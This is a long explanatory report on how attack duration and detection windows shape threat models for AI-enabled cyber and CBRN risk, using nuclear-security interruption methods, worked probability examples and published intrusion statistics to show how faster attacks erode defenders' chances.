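# Attack Timescales and Detection Windows in AI Threat Models for Cyber, Chemical, Biological and Nuclear Attack

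## What is a detection window, and when does the clock start?

A detection window is the time between the first act in an attack that other people could notice and the last moment at which noticing it could still prevent or limit the harm. Police forces, network security teams and suppliers of laboratory materials all depend on detection windows, and more recently the companies that build large AI models have come to depend on them too. These companies have to judge how dangerous it would be if somebody used a model to plan or carry out an attack, which depends partly on how likely other people are to catch the attacker. A plot that takes a year and leaves traces throughout gives many people a chance to stop it, while only the staff on shift have that chance if the plot runs overnight.

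In a cyber attack, someone breaks into computers, or disrupts them from outside, to steal or destroy data or to interfere with whatever the computers control. A chemical attack exposes people to a toxic substance, which often injures them within minutes or hours. A biological attack spreads a disease-causing microbe or a toxin made by a living organism. People infected with a microbe usually feel nothing at first, so days or weeks can pass between the release and the first patients. A nuclear attack is an explosion powered by splitting or fusing atomic nuclei, and so far only states have built nuclear weapons. AI companies usually group chemical, biological and nuclear weapons with radiological ones, which scatter radioactive material, under the abbreviation CBRN.

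### Threat models and why people write them

A threat model is a structured account of how an actor could get from intent to harm, and how likely and large the harm is. Halstead and Righetti (2026) use the term in much this way in *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms*, written at the research organisation GovAI. They point out that security engineers usually mean something narrower, the adversaries, attack paths and defences that bear on one particular target. Their own threat model concerns worms, which are malicious programs that spread from computer to computer by themselves. They break the risk down into how capable attackers are, how willing they are and how much damage a worm could do. Then they ask what would change if AI enabled a quarter of moderately skilled hackers, each working alone, to write the hardest component within three months of full-time effort. They estimate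 roughly $1 billion to $10 billion a year in extra expected damage from the first major worm attack, though the confidence intervals are wide and some of the inputs come from a survey of only about twenty people. The three months cover one hacker's work on one component, before the hacker has accessed anyone's network.

Developers need threat models to judge whether an AI system's score on a test, such as a hacking test, means it is safe enough to release. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, describes threat modelling in *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025) as working out in advance how various actors might use AI to cause severe harm. Its members then use the scenarios to decide what to test for and which safeguards to build. The Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier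 AI Frameworks* (2026) adds that once a company knows which steps delay attackers most, it can concentrate on making sure its AI model doesn't help with them.

The results inform decisions about deployment (making a model available to users). OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* includes threat models among the company's methods for identifying severe risks. In September 2026, the company announced in *Path to Astra* that its model Astra had reached the "Critical" level for cyber security and therefore needed stronger safeguards. Two months later, OpenAI gave a sister model, GPT-6 Cyber, the same rating and released it only to a small group of vetted customers, CNA reported in *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating*.

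Governments have begun to ask for this kind of analysis too. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act require developers of the most advanced models to publish and follow frameworks for managing catastrophic risks. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) gives the legal threshold for catastrophe as death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in damage. The European Union has a voluntary code of practice that companies can use to show they comply with its AI Act. Signatories commit to writing scenarios for each "systemic" risk, roughly a large-scale risk specific to the most capable models, and to modelling that risk, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Code of Practice Explorer*. The code's *Safety & Security Chapter* also requires signatories to complete a full assessment before they put a model on the European market.

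### The stages of a pathway

A pathway is the ordered series of stages that an attacker must complete, from first preparation to harm: planning, acquisition, production or access, delivery, and impact. For a weapon, this means choosing an aim, obtaining materials and equipment, making the weapon, bringing it to the target and using it. In a cyberattack, the intruder chooses a target, gathers tools and passwords, gets into the network and moves around in it, puts a payload in place and runs it. The payload is the part of malicious software that carries out the attacker's aim, such as encrypting the victim's files. Security specialists call the cyber version the kill chain. In this report, impact means the moment the weapon is used or the payload runs, even if the harm shows only later.

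There is no agreed list of attack stages. For biological attack, Anterola and colleagues use six: ideation, acquisition, enhancement, formulation, delivery and evasion. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) uses a different six: ideation, design, acquisition, build, release and amplification. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) starts from three elements: a hazard (an AI model with CBRN capabilities), an event (the release of an agent) and a consequence (mass injury and death), though it then traces the biological case in more detail. The three-part version is nearly useless on its own for a question about time, because everything a police officer or supplier might notice happens between the hazard and the event.

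Longer lists are also easy to mistake for timetables. Evasion comes last in Anterola and colleagues' table, but an attacker who wants to stay hidden has to evade detection from the beginning. Stages can overlap, and attackers go back to earlier ones when something fails. So one can't estimate how long an attack will take by adding up a duration for each stage.

Detection means that somebody outside the plot notices the attack, either while it is under way or afterwards. Interdiction means stopping the attacker before impact, by arrest, seizure, refusal of a purchase or eviction from a network. Post-impact response means limiting the harm after impact, for example by containing an outbreak, treating patients, patching software (installing an update that fixes the flaw) or restoring systems. Detection protects people only if somebody acts on it. The response time is the time from detecting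 an attack to taking an action that stops or limits it.

### One theft on several clocks

In an invented case, a small group decides on 1 March to steal card numbers from a retailer. Its members spend four months privately reading up on the company and its staff. On 1 July they register a web address that closely resembles the retailer's, which anyone watching new registrations could spot. They log in with an employee's password at ten in the evening on 1 September, copy the card numbers at two the next morning, and leave. The retailer discovers the theft on 23 September, and investigators name the thieves the following February.

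Three people could give different timescales for this attack and all be correct. A prosecutor could call it a six-month attack, the head of the retailer's security team would call it a four-hour attack, and a customer who wants to know why nobody warned her would talk about the three weeks.

| From | To | Length | What the figure helps to judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision to attack | Impact | Six months | How much planning the theft took |
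| First outside trace | Impact | Nine weeks | What people outside the group could have caught beforehand |
| First access | Impact | Four hours | How fast the security team had to be |
| Impact | Discovery | Three weeks | How long the thieves had the card numbers to themselves |
| Impact | Attribution | Five months | How long the thieves remained unidentified |

The longest figure for the time before impact is about 1,100 times the shortest, so a writer can support almost any claim about speed by choosing which interval to measure.

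The detection window depends on how long the defender needs to respond, so none of these rows is exactly the window, although some come close. Suppose that the security team needs two hours from an alarm to lock an intruder out. The alarm then has to come by midnight to save the card numbers, so only the first two of the four hours inside the network are useful for prevention. If the team needs a whole working day, an alarm from inside the network would come too late, and the theft could be prevented only if somebody had noticed the web address in July or August.

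If the thieves wait thirty days before using any of the numbers, the bank can still limit the harm by cancelling the cards. It has until the start of October, less the day or so that cancelling takes. The discovery on 23 September therefore comes in time, even though it comes three weeks after impact, because the first visible harm, a payment that some customer doesn't recognise, hasn't happened yet. Measured by the time available to limit the harm, the detection window opened on 1 July and lasted about thirteen weeks. If the group had instead stolen a product design and passed it to a competitor the same night, a discovery three weeks later would have done very little to limit the harm.

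The start of the window is harder to date than the end. The clock of intent starts with a decision that nobody else can see, and investigators usually date it afterwards from messages or confessions. The first preparatory act may be just as private. Even when people could notice an act, they often have no reason to. Thousands of people register web addresses every day, and the registration on 1 July looks sinister mainly in hindsight. A generous reading of "could notice" therefore produces long windows with little real chance of detection. The length of the window is best treated as an upper limit on the opportunity for detection, because the protection it gives also depends on the chance of detection at each point within it.

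What it means for AI to speed up an attack also depends on which clock is used. Uplift is the increase in an actor's success or speed from using AI, compared with the tools available without it, and developers count saved time as part of it. In the Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (2025), a model crosses a critical threshold if its help "meaningfully reduces the expertise, resources, or time" that low-skilled actors need to create a biological threat. The Forum's cyber report has nearly the same wording, which doesn't specify which part of the attack must get shorter. If a chatbot had halved the group's four months of private reading, the attack would have taken four months instead of six, without changing the detection window. If an AI agent had cut the four hours in the network to one, the total would hardly have changed, but a security team with a two-hour response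 time would have lost its chance to prevent the theft. A Meta threshold reproduced by the Forum is clearer because it compares the attacker's time with the defender's: automated discovery and reliable exploitation of serious, previously unknown software flaws "before defenders can find and patch them".

Real attacks raise the same difficulty. In April 2017 a group called the Shadow Brokers leaked powerful exploits (code that takes advantage of software flaws) from the US National Security Agency. According to Halstead and Righetti, attackers used them within two months in two destructive worms, WannaCry and NotPetya. WannaCry spread for seven hours before an accidental kill switch in its code halted it. The two months run from leak to use, so they measure how long defenders had to prepare once the exploits were public. The seven hours start at impact and measure how long the damage spread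 unchecked. Halstead and Righetti put that damage at about $1 billion. They consider developing the exploits by far the hardest part of making such a worm, but neither figure includes the time the agency spent on it.

### Hours against months

The common claim that cyber attacks take hours and weapons take months tends to compare different stages of an attack. The hours usually run from first access to impact, and the months from first preparation to a usable weapon. This mismatch is a reason to doubt the claim, which still needs testing. If it is right, the prospect of catching the attacker should count for more against a weapons programme than against an intrusion.

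Many cyber operations no longer look fast when measured on the longer clock. King and Rosen (2019), in *AI raises the risk of cyberattack*, wrote that most cyber attacks take considerable time and resources, especially for reconnaissance, and that they take longer against better defences. They were describing attacks run by people, before AI agents could carry out long stretches of an intrusion by themselves. Halstead and Righetti sort operations into five levels, which they take from the research organisation RAND. The lowest level is one person with limited expertise who spends several days and up to $1,000. The middle level is ten experienced professionals who spend several months and up to $1 million, and the highest is a thousand specialists who spend years and up to $1 billion. These levels are definitions of effort, not measurements of actual attacks, and they don't show when anyone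 could have noticed an attack. Still, they make it hard to claim that cyber operations in general take hours.

Weapons can look very fast on the shorter clock. A nuclear explosion is over almost at once, even if the programme behind it took years. This matters because AI companies select risks partly for their speed. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* gives "instantaneous or irremediable" as one of five criteria for the capabilities it tracks. The Frontier Model Forum likewise looks for harms that could be instantaneous or irreversible once triggered, and adds that such risks typically lack adequate warning signs before they fully appear. That seems right for some weapons after the trigger, but applied to the whole pathway it would contradict the idea that weapons programmes take months and leave traces. A reader who doesn't separate the two clocks could believe both claims.

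A better argument for the contrast draws on Anterola and colleagues' observation that the biological pathway, unlike the cyber one, has stages where the main obstacles are physical or depend on hands-on skill, and that AI affects the physical ones less. Physical work takes time that faster reasoning can't entirely remove, and some of it involves suppliers, premises and other people who might notice. This is a good reason to expect weapons programmes to remain slower than intrusions when both are timed the same way, and perhaps more visible, but it doesn't show by how much. Finding that out requires measuring both from the first act that others could notice to the last moment when noticing would still help.

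## How does time become protection in a threat model?

The length of a detection window sets only an upper limit on the protection it gives. The actual protection depends on the chance that defenders reach the attacker before impact, so a threat model must include an estimate of that chance. Engineers who guard nuclear sites have had a method for estimating it since the 1970s, and with small changes the method also works for a network intrusion that lasts an evening or a weapons programme that lasts a year.

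### Timely detection

At Sandia, a US national laboratory, Bennett (1977) described the method in *EASI* (Estimate of Adversary Sequence Interruption). An analyst could run EASI on a programmable pocket calculator. It follows an intruder along one route through a site and estimates the probability of interruption, the chance that guards get an alarm early enough to reach the intruder before the attack is complete. Thirty years later, Garcia (2007) still gave EASI an appendix in *Design and Evaluation of Physical Protection Systems*, a textbook for security engineers.

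The underlying principle is timely detection, which requires the response time to be shorter than the time the intruder still needs after the first detection (Aragon, 2013, *Physical Protection System Design*). The last detector on the route that satisfies this condition is the critical detection point. *The Outsider Interruption Algorithm* (Snell and Bingham, 1989) finds it by working backwards from the end of the route, adding up the times of the intruder's remaining tasks until the total exceeds the response time. Only detectors at or before that point count towards interruption.

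Bennett and Sasser (1978), in *EASI Program Improvements for HP-67 and TI-59 Calculators*, work through the case of a saboteur who needs 10.6 minutes on average, against guards who need four. There are three detectors on the route:

| Detector | Chance of detection | Time the saboteur still needs |
|---|---|---|
| Camera | 30% | 7.6 minutes |
| Sensor on the first door | 97% | 3.6 minutes |
| Sensor on the second door | 97% | 6 seconds |

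An alarm reaches the guards 90% of the time. Although two of the detectors are nearly perfect, the probability of interruption is only 0.35. The camera accounts for 0.27 of that (0.3 × 0.9). Guards responding to the first door sensor would arrive 24 seconds late on average, so that sensor adds only 0.08, and the second adds almost nothing.

The first door sensor contributes only because EASI allows the guards' response time and the intruder's task times to vary. The analyst enters an average and a standard deviation for the response and for each task. EASI assumes the times follow a normal distribution (a bell curve) and calculates, for each detector, the chance that guards alerted by it will arrive before the intruder finishes. For the first door sensor, this is about 13%. EASI multiplies that figure by the chance that the sensor raises the alarm and the chance that the camera failed to,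 then adds the result to the camera's contribution.

Bennett and Sasser then change one number at a time. Improving the camera from 30% to 80% raises the probability of interruption to 0.75. Cutting the response from four minutes to two instead raises it to 0.91, because the first door sensor now gives responders enough time to arrive. These gains eventually run out. In *Path Analysis* (2011), a Sandia training exercise, a faster response and two extra minutes of barriers raise the probability from 0.54 to 0.99, and adding another fence sensor after that leaves it at 0.99.

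The result also depends on what the defenders are trying to prevent. In a second example from Bennett and Sasser, the intruder wants to steal material and so must also get out with it. With the same average response time of four minutes, the probability of interruption is 0.91, largely because the thief's route takes about nine more minutes after the sensor on the first door. Snell and Bingham call stopping an intruder before the target "denial" and stopping a thief before the exit "containment". Anyone building a threat model has to make the same choice when setting the last moment at which detection is still useful.

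Guards who reach an intruder in time may still fail to stop them. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) guidance *Evaluation of Physical Protection Systems at Nuclear Facilities* (2025) separates interruption, the chance that guards reach the intruder in time, from neutralisation, the chance that they then stop the intruder or make the intruder give up. *Path Analysis* multiplies the two probabilities. If guards reach 90% of intruders in time and stop 80% of those they reach, the system stops 72%. The IAEA also counts detection as complete only once somebody has assessed what caused the alarm, so an alarm that a guard dismisses doesn't count as a detection.

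### Time-based security

Schwartau (1998), in *Time-based security explained*, brought similar reasoning to computer networks. He was arguing against what he called the fortress mentality, the belief that a high enough wall will keep attackers out. In his view attackers get through any static defence sooner or later, and a company on the internet has to let data in and out anyway. He and a colleague worked out the alternative on bar napkins in Warsaw, by his own account in Times Higher Education. A network is secure if its protection holds for longer than it takes to detect an attack and react to it:

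P > D + R

P is the protection time, D the detection time and R the reaction time. In another article Schwartau applies this to a jeweller's shop. An alarm on the window takes a second to go off, and the robbers expect the police two minutes later. If the window gives no protection, the robbers have 121 seconds inside. If the glass held for more than 121 seconds, the police would arrive before the robbers got in.

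Defenders of a network rarely know P or D. Schwartau calls protection unmeasurable and recommends relying on it less and speeding up detection and reaction. That is sensible advice for running a network, but the inequality can only classify an attack as stopped or not stopped. D is about a second for a shop window with an alarm, but it could be ten minutes or a year for an intruder who logs in with a stolen password, and nobody can say in advance which. A threat model therefore needs a probability distribution for D.

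### A general formula

Let T be the length of the pathway, measured from the first act that others could notice to impact, and let R now be the response time. If defenders can still limit the harm for a while after impact, T can run to the end of that period. Replacing P with T in Schwartau's inequality and rearranging gives D < T − R, so defenders must detect the attack within the first T − R of the pathway.

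Suppose the detection rate, r, is constant and T − R is divided into many short slices of length d. In each slice, defenders notice a previously unnoticed attack with probability rd, so the attacker gets through with probability 1 − rd. The probability of getting through every slice is the product of these probabilities, which approaches e^(−r(T − R)) as the slices get shorter, where e is about 2.718.

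Other chances to catch an attacker come at a single event, such as a screened purchase, and don't depend on how long the attack takes. If a checkpoint catches the attacker with probability q, the attacker passes it with probability 1 − q. An attacker who succeeds has to pass every checkpoint and also go unnoticed between them, so when T exceeds R:

chance of interruption = 1 − (1 − q₁)(1 − q₂)…(1 − qₙ) × e^(−r(T − R))

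When T is no longer than R, the exponential term becomes 1, because watching over time can't catch anyone soon enough.

A checkpoint belongs in the formula only if it leaves enough time for the response it triggers. If a supplier reports a suspicious order to the police, who need a week to act, the order has to come more than a week before impact. If the supplier refuses the order, detection and interdiction happen together, and the check counts at any point where the refusal would still prevent the attack. The same is true of software that automatically blocks a suspicious login. Each checkpoint therefore has its own response time and, in effect, its own critical detection point.

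A safeguard belongs in the detection rate if a faster attacker would meet it less often, and with the checkpoints otherwise. The IAEA's guidance has a formula for gradual theft of nuclear material that multiplies the chances of going undetected at each removal, each periodic stock-check and each exit from the site. The number of stock-checks depends on how long the theft takes, so they belong in the detection rate even though they look like checkpoints. A monthly check with a 6% chance of finding something is equivalent to a detection rate of about 0.002 a day, and a thief who finishes in half the time faces half as many checks. The IAEA's timeliness goals, which set how soon inspectors should notice missing material, address this dependence on time. The number of exits depends on what the thief has to do, regardless of speed, so exits count as checkpoints.

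### Two illustrative attacks

The numbers in both of these examples are invented, and they show how the formula behaves without estimating any real risk.

In the first example, a weapons pathway takes 180 days. Defenders detect it at a rate of 0.002 a day, which gives them about a 6% chance of noticing in any month and slightly over 50% in a year. They need seven days to respond, so they must detect the attack within the first 173 days. The attacker goes unnoticed for that long with probability e^(−0.002 × 173), or 71%, so the defenders interrupt 29% of such attacks. If the attacker needs only 90 days, the defenders interrupt 15%.

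The second is a four-hour intrusion into a network, with a detection rate of 0.5 an hour and a response time of one hour. The defenders have three useful hours and interrupt 78% of intrusions. If the intruder needs only two hours, they interrupt 39%, and if one hour is enough, they interrupt none. The last column of the table adds one checkpoint with a 30% chance of catching the attacker, assuming it comes early enough for defenders to respond or blocks the attacker on the spot.

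| Attack | Length | Response time | Interrupted without a checkpoint | Interrupted with a checkpoint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weapons pathway | 180 days | 7 days | 29% | 50% |
| Weapons pathway | 90 days | 7 days | 15% | 41% |
| Intrusion | 4 hours | 1 hour | 78% | 84% |
| Intrusion | 2 hours | 1 hour | 39% | 58% |
| Intrusion | 1 hour | 1 hour | 0% | 30% |
| Intrusion | 1 hour | 15 minutes | 31% | 52% |

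The first halving removes about half of the defenders' protection in both cases, including the long weapons pathway. After the second halving, defenders still interrupt 7% of the 45-day weapons attempts but none of the one-hour intrusions. The difference comes from the ratio of T to R. The weapons pathway starts at about 26 times the response time, so its protection declines gradually and reaches zero only when the pathway is about 26 times as fast. The intrusion starts at four times the response time, so a fourfold acceleration removes all protection.

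The length of an attack also changes which improvements help most. Against the 180-day pathway, cutting the response from seven days to one raises the chance of interruption from 29% to only 30%, whereas doubling the detection rate raises it to 50%. Against the one-hour intrusion, doubling the detection rate does not help if the response still takes an hour, but cutting the response to 15 minutes raises the chance of interruption from zero to 31%. The same cut adds only about seven percentage points against the original four-hour intrusion, so a faster response helps most when attackers have already become fast.

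The checkpoint holds up better than monitoring when an attack speeds up. With the checkpoint in place, halving the duration of the weapons pathway reduces the chance of interruption from 50% to 41%, a relative loss of about a fifth, compared with about half without it. In the one-hour intrusion, the checkpoint provides the only protection. But it works against a faster attack only if the attacker still has to pass through it and the response still arrives in time. A new method that doesn't need the screened purchase would bypass the checkpoint, even if the pathway took as long as before.

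Contrary to the usual intuition, defenders in the table interrupt the four-hour intrusion far more often than the 180-day programme, because I assumed a detection rate 6,000 times as high for the intrusion. Different assumptions would reverse the order, so the result isn't evidence about real intrusions or programmes. But it does show that a long pathway doesn't justify assuming that detection offers much protection unless there is also an argument for the value of r.

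### Where the assumptions give way

Assuming a constant detection rate is convenient but unrealistic, because some stages of an attack are much more visible than others. If the rates over the 180 days add up to the same total but all the visible activity falls in the final week, a seven-day response always comes too late, and the probability of interruption drops from 29% to zero. If it all falls in the first month, the probability is 30%. An average rate hides this difference, so a threat model should estimate r for each stage and add up the rates only as far as T − R.

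Speed can also change the detection rate. An intruder who copies data in one hour instead of four sends more per minute, which may be easier to spot. Suppose an attacker who works twice as fast is twice as noticeable on any given day. The 90-day weapons pathway then has a detection rate of 0.004 per day, and defenders interrupt 28% of attempts, almost as many as before the acceleration. They would interrupt 63% of two-hour intrusions instead of 39%, and still none of the one-hour intrusions. Much of the disagreement about how far faster attacks weaken detection is therefore about whether the chance of detection depends on elapsed time or on the attacker's activity.

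That zero comes partly from treating R as fixed. If the response is equally likely to take 30 or 90 minutes, the average is still one hour, but defenders interrupt 11% of the one-hour intrusions. EASI avoids the sudden drop by letting both the response time and the intrusion time vary. How long the pathway takes is also uncertain. Robinson, Wyss and Hendrickson, also at Sandia, criticise the traditional practice of adding up task times because it takes little account of uncertainty, complexity and the loss of efficiency when people perform many tasks in a row. An attacker who tires or has to repeat a step takes longer than the sum, which gives defenders more time.

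Multiplying the probabilities of passing each checkpoint assumes that passing one doesn't change the chance of passing the next. Three independent checkpoints that each catch 30% of attackers would together catch 66%. If whatever gets an attacker past the first also works on the other two, all three together catch only 30%. Aljumaily, Abed and Alseelawi (2026) multiply probabilities in the same way for layers of network defence in *Toward Responsible AI-Augmented Cyber Defense*. In their simulation, one layer detects 62% of attacks and three detect 95%, but they acknowledge that real attacks often evade related layers together. Repeating one check on the same person raises a similar problem. In *Evaluating Late Detection Capability Against Diverse Insider Adversaries*, Sicherman assesses two probabilities for each combination of adversary and check, rather than the one that simple multiplication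 would use, and then calculates the effect of periodic checks.

Extra detectors also produce more false alarms. Each layer in the simulation by Aljumaily and colleagues flags 5% of harmless events, so three layers together flag about 14%. If 2% of events are attacks, as in the simulation's test of human review, only about one alarm in eight is genuine. Someone has to sort the alarms, which takes up part of R. Software can shorten that part. *Retrieval-Augmented LLMs for Security Incident Analysis* (Cadet, Singh and colleagues, 2026) describes a system built on language models that analyses the logs of a malware incident in one to two minutes. People or other software still have to choose a response and carry it out.

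Attackers also differ in how easily they are detected, and the ones who last are not typical. Suppose that half of all attackers are careless and have a detection rate of 0.004 a day, while the other half are careful and never noticed. The average rate is still 0.002, but over 180 days defenders interrupt 25% of attempts instead of 29%, and extra time can never raise that figure above 50%. By day 173 defenders have noticed half of the careless attackers, so two thirds of those still unnoticed are careful. Because long survival is evidence of skill, the detection rate for an attacker who has already lasted months should be lower than the rate at the start.

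*A Novel Model of Cyber Combat* (2024), from the US research organisation CNA, describes a model that supports this. In the model, intrusions end very quickly unless the attackers are several orders of magnitude better at avoiding detection than the defenders are at detecting them. CNA reports that the model's distribution of intrusion lengths matches real-world data. This selection effect applies to estimates of r from past cases, which also leave out plots that nobody discovered. The result also means that helping attackers hide can hurt defenders as much as helping them move faster. In the 180-day example, halving the detection rate reduces the chance of interruption to 16%, about the same as halving the time.

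Attackers may also choose the route with the least protection. The IAEA judges a site by its most vulnerable route, which can take a lot of work to find. One test layout in Snell and Bingham's paper had about 6.7 million combinations of route and tactic. The paper gives routes too short for guards to respond in time a probability of interruption of zero and lists them first. A threat model that follows one typical route, or averages over several, will overstate protection against attackers who know where the weak route is. Many attackers won't know, so the weakest route gives a cautious lower estimate of protection that shouldn't be used to represent every attacker.

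The formula leaves out deterrence, the effect on people who never start an attack because they expect to fail. *Here's How Real Security Systems Should Be Designed* (Purvis, 2013), an interview with Garcia, says her approach relies on detection and delay and treats deterrence as having little value for securing an asset. A threat model can still include deterrence in its estimate of how many people attempt an attack, as long as it doesn't count the same effect again in the chance of interruption.

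Finally, the time an attacker spends preparing in private gives defenders no protection, as with the card thieves' months of reading. Bennett and Sasser likewise exclude whatever an intruder does before reaching the first sensor. If an attack takes 180 days and nobody could notice anything in the first 90, defenders interrupt 15% of attempts. Halving either the private or the visible stage would save the attacker 45 days, but only halving the visible stage would lower the interruption rate, to 7%.

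## How fast are cyber intrusions, and how long do defenders have?

Security companies publish yearly figures on how fast real intrusions spread and how long they go unnoticed. In 2025, criminals took half an hour on average to get from the first computer they broke into to a second one. Half of the intrusions that one large firm investigated that year had lasted two weeks or more before anybody noticed them. Together with the histories of some well-documented operations, these figures give a fair idea of how long defenders have, although neither measures the length of an attack or a detection window.

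### What the companies measure

Dwell time is how long an intruder is in a network before anyone detects them. The best-known figures come from Mandiant, a Google-owned firm that organisations call in after a break-in. Its *M-Trends 2026 Report* (2026) covers its investigations of targeted attacks in 2025. The median dwell time was 14 days, up from 11 in 2024. The median was 122 days both for espionage and for North Korean IT workers, who get hired under false identities and gain the access that comes with the job. Cases involving BRICKSTORM, a backdoor (a hidden way back in) that intruders plant on network equipment, averaged 393 days. Kutscher (2026) explains in *M-Trends 2026* that routers and similar devices usually can't run the security software that monitors laptops and servers, so that software is unlikely to detect an intruder who stays on them.

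Breakout time is how long an intruder takes to move from the first system they access to a second. CrowdStrike (2026), which sells intrusion-detection software, reports an average of 29 minutes for criminal intrusions in 2025. It calls this a 65% increase in speed, which implies about 48 minutes the year before, and links the change to AI. The fastest breakout took 27 seconds. In one intrusion, the attackers began copying data out within four minutes of getting in.

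Until breakout, the security team can contain an intrusion by isolating one computer. Afterwards it has to find every machine the intruder has touched. But an intruder who has reached a second machine has usually not finished. A ransomware gang, which encrypts a victim's files and demands payment, will often want administrator rights and a way to destroy the backups before it starts encrypting. A team that needs an hour to respond could not have stopped the four-minute theft and would miss the average breakout, but it might still prevent the encryption.

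Some criminals specialise in breaking into systems and then pass the access to another group, which carries out the attack. The median time from first access to this hand-off fell from over eight hours in 2022 to 22 seconds in 2025. It fell because the first group used to sell its access on underground markets but now often installs the second group's malware during the initial infection. The hand-off can then happen without anyone in the second group touching a keyboard. Defenders can still have time after the hand-off because, as Mandiant notes, the second group uses the access on its own timeline. Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds* describes a case in which about 70 minutes passed between the infection and the second group's first hands-on activity, and the group still had to destroy backups and deploy its ransomware after that. Hand-offs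 of this kind featured in only 9% of the 2025 investigations, up from 4% in 2022.

Defenders have lost the period when stolen access sat unused on a market and a routine clean-up would have removed it. This makes minor malware alerts more urgent than they look. Attackers used an earlier compromise to get in in 30% of ransomware operations in 2025, twice the share in 2024, and Kutscher advises security teams to treat such alerts as signs of a second intrusion to come.

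Time to exploit is the time from the publication of a patch for a software flaw to the flaw's first known use against any victim. It is negative if the attack comes first. Google's researchers measured an average of 63 days in 2018 and −1 day in 2024, according to Help Net Security, and they estimate −7 days for 2025. Kutscher takes this to mean that attackers routinely exploit flaws before a patch exists, but the average alone can't show that, because a few very early attacks can make it negative even when most patches come first. For example, if attackers exploit three flaws 10, 20 and 30 days after the patch and a fourth 88 days before it, the average is −7 days. CrowdStrike reports that attackers exploited 42% of vulnerabilities before public disclosure, presumably meaning 42% of those exploited at all. If so, most were first exploited after disclosure, although disclosure and patching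 don't always coincide.

Patching also protects against attackers who start using a flaw after its patch is released. At least two groups used a flaw in Microsoft's SharePoint software before the patches of July 2025, and three more used it afterwards. Customers who patched at once had some protection against the later three. The earliest victims had no patch to install, so they depended on other defences or on noticing the intruder after the break-in.

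| Measure | Clock starts | Clock stops | 2025 figure | Earlier figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dwell time | First access | Detection | 14 days (median) | 11 days in 2024 |
| Breakout time, criminals only | First access | Move to a second system | 29 minutes (average) | About 48 minutes in 2024 |
| Hand-off time | First access | Second group has access | 22 seconds (median) | Over 8 hours in 2022 |
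| Time to exploit | Patch published | First known attack | −7 days (estimated average) | 63 days in 2018 |

### Why dwell time can rise while breakout time falls

The same intruder can reach a second machine in half an hour and then stay for four months, so intruders can be breaking out faster and also staying longer. Moving quickly at the start helps a spy as well as a thief, because it gets the intruder off the one computer where somebody may have seen an alert.

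The two figures also cover different kinds of attackers. CrowdStrike's average covers criminals, while Mandiant's median includes spies and fraudulent employees, who have become more common in its caseload. Espionage groups made up 16% of the groups Mandiant observed in 2025, up from 8%, while financially motivated groups fell from 55% to 41%. Such a shift can raise the median even if no attacker changes behaviour. If five intrusions last 3, 6, 11, 20 and 122 days, the median is 11. If another 122-day spying operation replaces the three-day theft, the median becomes 20. Mandiant attributes most of the actual rise to long-running espionage and North Korean IT workers.

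A short dwell time doesn't necessarily mean that defenders are doing well. Ransomware gangs reveal their intrusions because they want to be paid, and in 44% of Mandiant's ransomware cases the victim learned of the intrusion from the attackers. If a gang gets in on Monday, encrypts everything on Thursday and leaves a note, the dwell time is three days, even though the defenders detected nothing in time to prevent the attack. Faster gangs would lower the median dwell time, just as better security teams would.

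Detection time varies with who discovers the intrusion. Across all the 2025 investigations, organisations found the first evidence themselves in 52% of cases, up from 43% in 2024. Outsiders told them in 34% of cases, and the attackers did in 14%. Help Net Security reports that organisations that found the intrusion themselves did so after about nine days. For those that heard from outsiders, the median was 25 days, up from 11 in 2024.

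### From dwell time to a detection rate

Dwell time can give a rough estimate of the detection rate, which is otherwise the hardest number to find in a threat model. If the chance of detection were the same every day, a median of 14 days would mean defenders notice about 5% of the remaining intruders each day. The 122 days for espionage would mean 0.6% a day, or 16% a month. The BRICKSTORM average of 393 days would mean about 0.25% a day, which is close to the 0.2% assumed earlier for an imaginary weapons programme.

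These rates are far below the 0.5 an hour used earlier for a hypothetical four-hour intrusion. At 5% a day, defenders who need an hour to respond would interrupt 0.6% of such intrusions instead of 78%. The 0.6% is probably too low, because thieves in a hurry set off more alarms than spies do, and the median dwell time includes both. Still, anyone who assumes that network defenders usually catch fast intruders needs evidence of a much higher detection rate than dwell times suggest.

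The true rates for stealthy intruders may be lower still, because dwell time can't be measured for undiscovered intrusions. Ransom notes also distort the calculation, because they end the dwell time without defenders detecting the intrusion themselves.

Average breakout times have a different bias because they leave out intruders whom defenders evict from the first computer before breakout. Slow intruders give defenders more time to evict them, so the average probably makes intruders look faster than they are. An average of 29 minutes also doesn't show how many intruders took five minutes or two hours.

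It can be unclear when an intrusion began. Many organisations keep logs for only 90 days, so after a 393-day intrusion the record of how the intruder got in is usually gone. Some intruders also wipe logs and falsify the dates on files. If investigators have to date the intrusion from the oldest surviving trace, they'll underestimate the dwell time.

Mandiant and CrowdStrike both sell protection against the threat they measure. Mandiant's figures cover organisations whose intrusions were serious enough to bring in outside investigators, and CrowdStrike's come from its own threat hunters and analysts. Nobody has drawn a random sample of the world's networks, so these figures are better evidence about orders of magnitude, and about changes within one company's caseload, than about the typical intrusion.

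### Operations that took months or years

The dwell and breakout figures all start at first access. In *The Subversive Trilemma*, Maschmeyer instead measures from when the hackers begin developing an operation to when it ends. He used forensic reports, leaked documents and interviews to examine five operations against Ukraine between 2014 and 2017, all attributed to Russian-sponsored groups. The fastest, an attempt to disrupt the 2014 presidential election, took two to three months, and the slowest took 31 months.

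His account of the 2015 attack on Ukraine's power grid gives dates for each stage. On 12 May 2014 Sandworm, a group attributed to Russian military intelligence, emailed employees of Ukrainian energy companies from a hacked server at a Portuguese university. The emails were about Ukraine's railways, and somebody opened the attachment. The hackers took another five months to reach the systems that control physical equipment, and fourteen more to learn how to operate them. At 3:30 p.m. on 23 December 2015 they disconnected about thirty substations by entering commands manually. The blackout affected 230,000 people and lasted six hours.

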